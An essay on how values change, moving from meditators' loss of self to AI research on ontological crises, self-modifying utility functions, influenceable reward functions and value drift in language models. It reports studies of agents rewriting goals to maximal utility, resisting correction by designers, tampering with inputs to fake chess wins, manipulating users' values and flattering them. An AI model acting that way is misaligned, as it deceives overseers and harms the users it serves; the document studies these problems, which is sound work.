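Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The varieties of contemplative experience*, studied Western Buddhists who had found some of their meditation experiences difficult or distressing. Lindahl and Britton later analysed interviews with 68 practitioners, including a few from a follow-up study. Forty-nine described a change in their sense of self without being asked about it directly. Of these, 27 found such a change distressing and 22 said it made it harder to function. Another 22 reported neither problem.

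The effects depended on what had changed. The most common change was a weaker boundary between the person and the world. Of the 34 people who reported it, 12 found it distressing. One man was raking leaves when the rake, the ground and the sky all seemed to be him. Fourteen people lost the basic feeling of existing, and nine of them found this distressing. People who reported more kinds of change were more likely to have trouble functioning, though the correlation was modest (0.35).

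Some accounts fit the Buddhist promise. One woman saw her thoughts arise without belonging to anyone, and felt "an immense freedom". Others were much worse. After a retreat devoted to no-self, a woman froze with terror on a two-block walk home and had agoraphobia for nine years. A mother of two young children felt she was several inches to the right of her body. She put the children to bed and kissed them as usual, but for a year she felt nothing for them.

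Another woman forgot her own name on retreat. When people mentioned an ice cream they liked, she wondered how they knew they liked it. She seems to have lost much of her ability to rank things, unlike the prospective parent, who exchanges one ranking for another. It is hard to see how she could have judged the change from her later standpoint.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio would expect such problems. He argues that a sense of self makes people care what happens to them, and that they couldn't survive without it. His evidence comes from patients with conditions such as akinetic mutism, who hardly move or speak. Albahari replies that brain damage may explain their helplessness, and that Damasio did not study meditators. She cites findings that in experienced meditators the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, reacts less to emotional sounds, and that they pay attention with less effort.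 She speculates that constant, impartial attention could keep a person safe without self-concern. Lindahl and Britton's results give reason to doubt this, since wider losses of self in their sample went with more impairment. But they recruited people who had run into difficulties, so their figures don't show how often meditation goes wrong or whether anyone reaches the state Albahari describes.

*Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview* (Wood, Kock and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who had had an intense experience that became central to their identity. One of them, Diego, felt his body vanish into a void and thought he was about to be "snuffed out", in the most terrifying moment of his life. Later, while hugging his wife, he felt a love for which he would give up his own identity. When he next lost his sense of self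 in meditation, he was at peace. His terror therefore did not predict how he would feel about losing his sense of self once he understood it differently. But the interviews took place afterwards, and the researchers had selected people for whom the experience mattered, so the study doesn't show how often terror turns into peace.

### The comparison with psychedelics

Drugs can produce similar states within hours. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues published a controlled study in which volunteers took psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, in one session and a stimulant in another. Many later counted the psilocybin session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. *Enlightenment and the Psychology of Self-Transcendence* quotes a participant in the team's research who "didn't know where I ended and my surroundings began", and presents this alongside Buddhist accounts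 of meditation.

Unlike interviews with meditators, these experiments let researchers decide who takes which drug and when, so they can be fairly confident that the psilocybin caused the difference. But it is hard to hide from volunteers which drug they have taken, and volunteers who call the experience meaningful may be judging it by values the experience gave them. It is also unclear whether the drug and the meditation produce the same change. *Psychedelics, meditation, and self-consciousness* argues that loss of self takes several forms. For instance, a person may lose track of her life story without losing the sense of having a body.

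### Does the later standpoint correct a mistake?

Buddhists claim that the later standpoint is right and the earlier one was wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Losing Ourselves* summarises Garfield's version, in which people can't strictly lose their selves because they never had any. But a beginner can describe what she fears losing without mentioning a self. She may mean her ambitions, her special love for her own children and her wish to be alive in ten years. These certainly exist, and the change might weaken all of them.

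Albahari's argument is more convincing for someone who already accepts the teaching. The frightened lecturer believes there is no self, so by her own standards her fear is a mistake. If meditation removed it, her feelings would match her beliefs, and she could explain her old fear much as MacIntyre requires. Albahari contrasts her with someone who takes mescaline and feels that they now see the world more correctly. That person has learned what mescaline is like, but has probably not corrected any error.

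Someone who doesn't yet accept the teaching is closer to the mescaline case, because the experience itself may be what convinces her. The interviews by Wood and colleagues show how unreliable such conviction can be. After their experiences, Dorothy was sure that her dead father's soul lived on, while Alexander was sure that humans have no soul, so at least one of them was wrong. Albahari notes that Buddhist communities check claims of insight by watching whether the person still shows anger, fear or pride. Such checks could show that her craving has gone, but not that her new belief is true.

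Even if the belief that there is no lasting self is true, it might not follow that the old concerns were mistaken. Mark Siderits has argued that treating oneself as a person is a useful convention, because people suffer less if they look after their future. If he is right, a woman who saves for her old age is making no mistake, even though no lasting self will enjoy the money.

Anger is more plausibly a mistake. Chadha and Nichols, in *Living without Anger*, cite the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa, who asks an angry person what he is angry with. It can hardly be the offender's hair or nails, and the mental states behind the offence have already ceased. But anger also discourages people from mistreating others. In economic games, players pay to punish those who take advantage of the group, and the offenders then cooperate more. A society without anger would need another way to discourage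 mistreatment. Chadha and Nichols (2023), in *Gratitude Without a Self*, make a similar point about gratitude, and suggest that the Buddhist practice of rejoicing in gifts could supply some of its benefits. Chadha (2021), in *Eliminating Selves and Persons*, adds that the no-self teaching would force people to reconsider praise, blame and compensation. She presents this as an alternative to take seriously, but does not recommend it.

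Buddhaghosa's question seems to threaten compassion too, since the sufferer also consists of passing events. The Buddhist monk Śāntideva answered that suffering is bad whether or not it belongs to a self. The beginner also wants less suffering, so the two standpoints share that aim. Śāntideva's answer supports caring about strangers' pain as well as one's own, and *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield et al., 2014) connects the teaching with ethics in this way. But his answer doesn't show that the beginner was wrong to want other things too. If she stops wanting to finish her novel and doesn't mind, there is no suffering to count against the change, but by her earlier values she has lost something.

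This also makes it hard to separate an attainment from an illness. Lindahl and Britton found that some meditators first took a change for an illness, then accepted it as progress once it had settled and they could control it. Others first took a change for progress and later for an illness. The mother who felt nothing for her children called that year hell. If she had felt calm about it, she might have taken it for insight, although her children would have been no better off. So her own verdict shouldn't be the only test, and it matters whether she still responds to other people's needs.

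### What a beginner can be told

Suppose Tess signs up for a ten-day silent retreat because she sleeps badly. The organisers can tell her something about the risks. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* reports that about 25% of 342 meditators surveyed had had unwanted effects, most of them short-lived. In another survey, 32% of 1,120 meditators had felt fear, dread or terror during or just after meditating. These figures may be too low if people who had bad experiences gave up meditating and did not take part. They also cover much more than a loss of self, so Tess would still have no reliable figure for that risk.

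*Progress or Pathology* reports that 72% of practitioners in the interview project first had difficulties on intensive retreats, so Tess could reasonably start with something shorter. Screening for a history of psychiatric illness or trauma would be of limited help, because nearly half of those who described a changed sense of self had no such history, and having one did not predict who would be distressed or impaired.

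If Wood and colleagues are right that losing one's sense of self is transformative in Paul's sense, the organisers can't fully tell Tess what it would be like. But they can tell her how her values might change. They could say that some people who continue with the practice come to care less about their careers, their possessions or their own survival, and that Buddhist teachers regard this as success. Tess can understand that well enough to say no. For the reasons Harman gave, telling her that she will be glad afterwards would not answer her refusal.

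People who join a mindfulness course for stress may never get the chance to refuse the idea of no-self. Lindahl and Britton report that instructors on such courses learn to avoid the words "I" and "my", and teach participants to say "anger is present" instead of "I am angry". One textbook tells participants that their thoughts are not really "mine" or "me". This teaching may help someone who is tormented by her thoughts, and accepting it is a long way from becoming an arahant. But it comes from a tradition that aims at a much larger change, and participants should know that before they start.

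Tess also needs to know how her teachers would respond if things went badly. One man in the interviews kept telling his teachers that he felt as if he wasn't there. They told him to focus on the sensation, and he gathered that they considered it "just another impurity". Tess could agree with her sister beforehand on what would end her retreat, whatever Tess or her teachers said at the time. The agreement would resemble the promise Parfit's young Russian asked of his wife.

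They would be easy to justify if Tess forgot her name or was too frightened to walk home, because she would want help under her present values and probably under her later ones too. But she might instead phone on the ninth day, calm and sleeping well, to say that she no longer cares about the promotion she has worked towards for years and would like to stay another month. Her sister can ask whether she is eating, whether she can still disagree with her teachers and whether she remembers why the promotion mattered. If the answers are reassuring, her sister has to choose between following Tess's earlier instructions and doing what Tess now asks.

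## AI systems whose world models and values change, 2011 to 2026

An artificial agent may replace its world model, which is its representation of what exists and how those things behave, with one that lacks the things its values were about. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A meditator who comes to believe that there is no self is in a similar position, because many of her old wishes were about that self.

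De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not include them at all. It now predicts events better, but it has no way to score them.

People's world models and values can change too. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of someone who used to consider private blasphemy very serious but, after losing their religious faith, thinks it hardly matters.

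Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, such as receiving a high reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the outside world, and an agent that pursues only a signal may find a way to manipulate that signal instead.

### Matching new states to old ones

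De Blanc looked for a systematic way to carry an agent's utilities over from its old world model to its new one. The models he considered have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. Each action moves the world to another state with some probability, and each state produces sensor readings with some probability. The programmers give a utility to every state of the old model.

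The method then matches each new state to one or more old ones. If φ(o|n) is the share of new state n that it matches to old state o, and U(o) is the old state's utility, the new state's utility is

V(n) = φ(o<sub>1</sub>|n)U(o<sub>1</sub>) + φ(o<sub>2</sub>|n)U(o<sub>2</sub>) + …

A second matching goes from the old states to the new ones. De Blanc's program tests a pair of matchings by translating a new state into the old model, using the old model to predict what an action would do, and translating the prediction back. The result should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as the translated prediction gives less probability to the outcomes the model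 predicts directly. The program adds up the disagreement over all states and actions and searches for the pair of matchings with the smallest total.

Suppose a robot's old model has two states, a dark lamp with a utility of 0 and a lit lamp with a utility of 1, and pressing the switch changes one into the other. The robot then learns that the lamp can run on mains power or on a battery, so its new model has one dark state and two lit ones. Pressing the switch when the lamp is dark lights it from either source with equal probability, and pressing it again turns the lamp off. The best matching between the models pairs dark with dark and maps both new lit states to the old one. In the other direction, the old lit state maps to each new lit state with probability one half. The two models' predictions then agree exactly, and the new dark state gets a utility of 0 while both lit states get 1.

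This seems right, but the matching depends only on what the robot can do and sense. If the owner needs the battery for a burglar alarm, she will care about a difference that the method does not capture.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best match paired the ends of the old corridor with those of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares, with shares of 0.503 and 0.496. As expected, the right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other squares got 0. The split did no harm because both inner squares had a utility of 0. If their utilities had been 0 and 10, the new middle square would have got about 5, and nothing in the original goal supports that figure.

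### When nothing in the new model fits

The difficulty is worse when an old distinction disappears. Suppose a robot looks after a basin in a church. In its old model, an empty basin has a utility of 6, a basin of ordinary water 0 and a basin of blessed water 10. Its sensor shows only whether the basin is wet. The robot then adopts a model with two states, empty and full, in which a blessing changes nothing. The old empty state clearly matches the new one, but the method has to match full to a mixture of blessed water, with share p, and ordinary water, with share 1 − p. This gives a full basin a utility of 10p.

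If the robot can only wait or drain the basin, only waiting leaves water in it. The old model predicts that ordinary water will stay ordinary and blessed water will stay blessed. The total disagreement is −ln(1 − p) − ln p, which is smallest when p = 1/2. A full basin has a utility of 5 and an empty one has a utility of 6, so the robot drains it.

Suppose the robot can also play a recorded blessing. The old model predicts that this leaves blessed water in the basin, whichever kind was there before. Three of its four predictions about undrained water now end in blessed water. The disagreement becomes −ln(1 − p) − 3 ln p, which is smallest when p = 3/4. A full basin gets 7.5, and the robot keeps the water.

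The robot's decision has changed because of a recording that, according to its new model, does nothing. The method still gives an answer, but one that depends on an irrelevant fact about the robot. To do better, someone would have to know why blessed water was worth having, and the utilities don't include the reason. Water that people believe to be blessed may still be worth 10 if the point was to comfort the congregation, but it may be worth nothing if the point was the blessing itself. Chemists who gave up phlogiston similarly had to decide whether they still needed to explain why metals are alike.

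De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent changes its model only to make it more accurate. Naiff and Goel, who discuss agents that should change the world as little as possible, warn that such an agent could gain by adopting a model in which its impact looks small.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

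An agent with access to its own program might also change its goals directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would do so. In their model, the agent chooses an action and its next utility function at every step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and its weight in the total is a constant fraction of the previous step's weight. If that fraction is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, reached when every step has a utility of 1.

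Their example is a program that is rewarded for winning at chess. A bug in the text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that good chess would earn 0.5 per step under the original function, for a total of 5. After the replacement, the program would have no reason to play well, and its moves would earn only 0.1 per step under the original function, for a total of 1.

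| Agent | Utilities it uses to score the future | How it predicts its later moves | Total if it rewrites its goals | Total if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at each step | As if its way of choosing moves stayed the same | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | As if its way of choosing moves stayed the same | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present ones | From the goals it will then have | 1 | 5 |

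Everitt and colleagues proved that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to change its utility function to one that assigns the highest utility to everything. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may change its goals by accident, because it doesn't consider that new goals would change how it acts. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its later actions just as good, judged by its original utility function.

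Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe without that condition, however it breaks ties. But they assumed that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. The agent might also tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, since this changes the agent's inputs but not its utility function.

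The hedonistic agent resembles someone who takes Bricker's complacency pill. It also shows why Bykvist's rule counts only rational and autonomous attitudes. The realistic agent is at the opposite extreme and considers only its present values, like someone who follows the present-aim theory.

Keeping the original goals is a good idea only if they were right. If the designers made a mistake and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the corrected version would do worse when judged by the mistaken goals. If they want it to learn better goals from people, it will prefer to stop learning. The theorem therefore shows how to keep an agent's values fixed, but not how to decide whether a change would improve them.

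### Serving people whose values change

An AI assistant may face much the same choice as Tess's sister. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

The assistant may also have caused the change in values. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems should learn human values statistically, because people can't describe them adequately with rules. But a system that scores each outcome by the values people have at the time could raise its scores by making people easier to please. Hibbard's remedy was a utility function that scores outcomes at one time by the values people have at another, so that the world of 2050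 could be scored by the values people had in 2030. People in 2050 might then have to live by values they had good reason to give up. Hibbard also discusses systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve.

Engineers often model a decision with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores every step. To state the problem in a general form, Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind. An action can change θ as well as the world. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

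In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob values doing nothing at 0 and the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step, five exposures are worth −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so it converts him. It also converts him if it scores all five by his final values, which makes them worth 500, but it leaves him alone if it uses his initial values, which make them worth −500.

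However, a system that serves a person's initial values can still change those values. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this would turn him against being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what it would mean to serve such a person well, and found a weakness in each.

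| Notion | How it scores a course of action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's values at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the person's values at the end | Gives the system a free hand to influence them |
| Initial reward | By the person's values at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that |
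| Constrained real-time reward | By the values at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | By present values, one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could have must rate it at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

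Making an AI system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent bad influence. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next step will show clickbait, because people click now and lose trust later. A system that plans further ahead avoids this mistake, but it can also gain from converting Bob, which yields reward only from the third exposure.

Some current methods resemble notions in the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks rely on people's values at each step. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to using final values. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

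ParetoUD compares options only within each set of values, so nobody has to put Bob's earlier and later values on one scale. This is an advantage, but it also means that ParetoUD can allow a large loss. Pettigrew's unhappy parent favours parenthood both before and after he adopts, so ParetoUD would let a system steer him into it, even though he would go from a life he rates 120 to one he rates 12. Pettigrew's weighted average can account for the loss if the numbers are on one scale.

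The numbers also don't show how a change came about. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe an influence that seems desirable. For instance, a boy might hate his first piano lesson and love all the later ones, and give them the same scores as Bob gave the conspiracy theories. Telling the two cases apart would require asking the sort of questions that separated Martin's insight from Ines's indoctrination, such as whether Bob could still listen to the other side.

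### How training changes a language model's answers

The agents in these proofs maximise a utility function that someone has written down. Language models don't come with one, so researchers infer their values from their answers, which is less certain. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, a phase called post-training.

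Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved versions of several models at intervals during post-training and asked each version the same 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model learned from real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of that training. With a different set of examples, the same model's probability of a supportive answer rose instead, by 0.15. Later training on people's choices between two answers usually had little effect, because the two answers tended to express similar values.

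Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training can remove a model's preference. They trained models on various mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. A second round of training to imitate answers, using a roughly balanced mixture, removed the preference, however strong it had been. Training on comparisons between a chosen and a rejected answer left most of it in place, and removing an extreme preference this way required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

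A model's training history could affect how easily its preference was overridden, even when that history no longer showed in its answers. Among models that favoured Republican answers after two rounds of training, some had been neutral after the first round and others had favoured those answers from the start. When Liu and colleagues tried to override the preference while the models were answering, the flip rate was 10% for those that had been neutral and 2% for the others.

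Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied agents that could edit their own values. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions. Their only memory between sessions was what they had saved in files. At the start of each session they read a short statement of values. One statement favoured openness and included an instruction to prefer bold changes, while another favoured conservation and included an instruction to reuse proven approaches.

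Among agents with fixed statements, those with openness statements did best on average across six tasks and those with conservation statements did worst. Liang and colleagues then let agents rewrite their statements in one of the tasks, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon. They did ten runs for each starting statement.

| Values at the start | Mean score with fixed values | Mean score when agents could revise them |
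|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The range between the best and worst means shrank to about a third of its original size. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of an agent's values. Their results support this only in part, since revision hurt the agents that started with openness but helped those that started with conservation. A higher contest score also doesn't show that a value is better. Both groups moved towards the scores of agents with no stated values, which suggests that the original statements had lost some of their influence. A useful next test would be to ask an agent that still has the original statement whether it approves of the revised one.

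### What a trained model's approval shows

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a long description of the values it wants its Claude models to have (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude to understand their reasoning and ideally agree with it. But the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training, so a trained model would probably tend to agree with it whether or not it was right. Ullmann-Margalit and Harman found the same problem with a person's approval when it results from the choice itself. Disagreement would be more informative to developers, because the training makes it less likely.

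Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", so oversight doesn't depend on the model's approval. They make this request because training is far from perfect and a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. A realistic agent would do nearly the opposite, resisting any correction that counted as a loss by its present goals. Askell and Carlsmith also expect parts of the document to look misguided later, and intend to revise it.

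Earlier versions of a model can help shape later ones. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training material and rank possible responses, and the company can use the material and rankings to train future versions. This gives the earlier standpoint some influence over the later one, but it could also pass on a flaw. Liu and colleagues found that a model's preferences can carry over to another model that learns from its output, even when that output contains no explicit questions of opinion.

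### Stored versions and chosen changes

Developers can keep a copy of a model from before a change and question it afterwards, as Bhatia and colleagues did. A parent who wonders what she used to value has to rely on her memory or a diary. Developers can also show each version the other's answers and ask for objections, which a prospective parent can't do with her future self.

The old version's values also came from training, and it lacks whatever the new version has learned, so it isn't an impartial judge. But developers can give it some of that information and ask again. If it no longer objects, the change looks more like a corrected mistake. If it still objects, the two versions may simply have different values, like a prospective parent before and after having a child.

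A model's new values also depend heavily on the examples its developers pick, whereas a parent's come largely from her attachment to her child. By picking different examples, developers could probably produce a successor that approved of almost any change they made, so they need a justification other than its approval to offer the people the model will affect. If those people have good objections, the developers can go back to the saved copy, which avoids the traces that retraining may leave.
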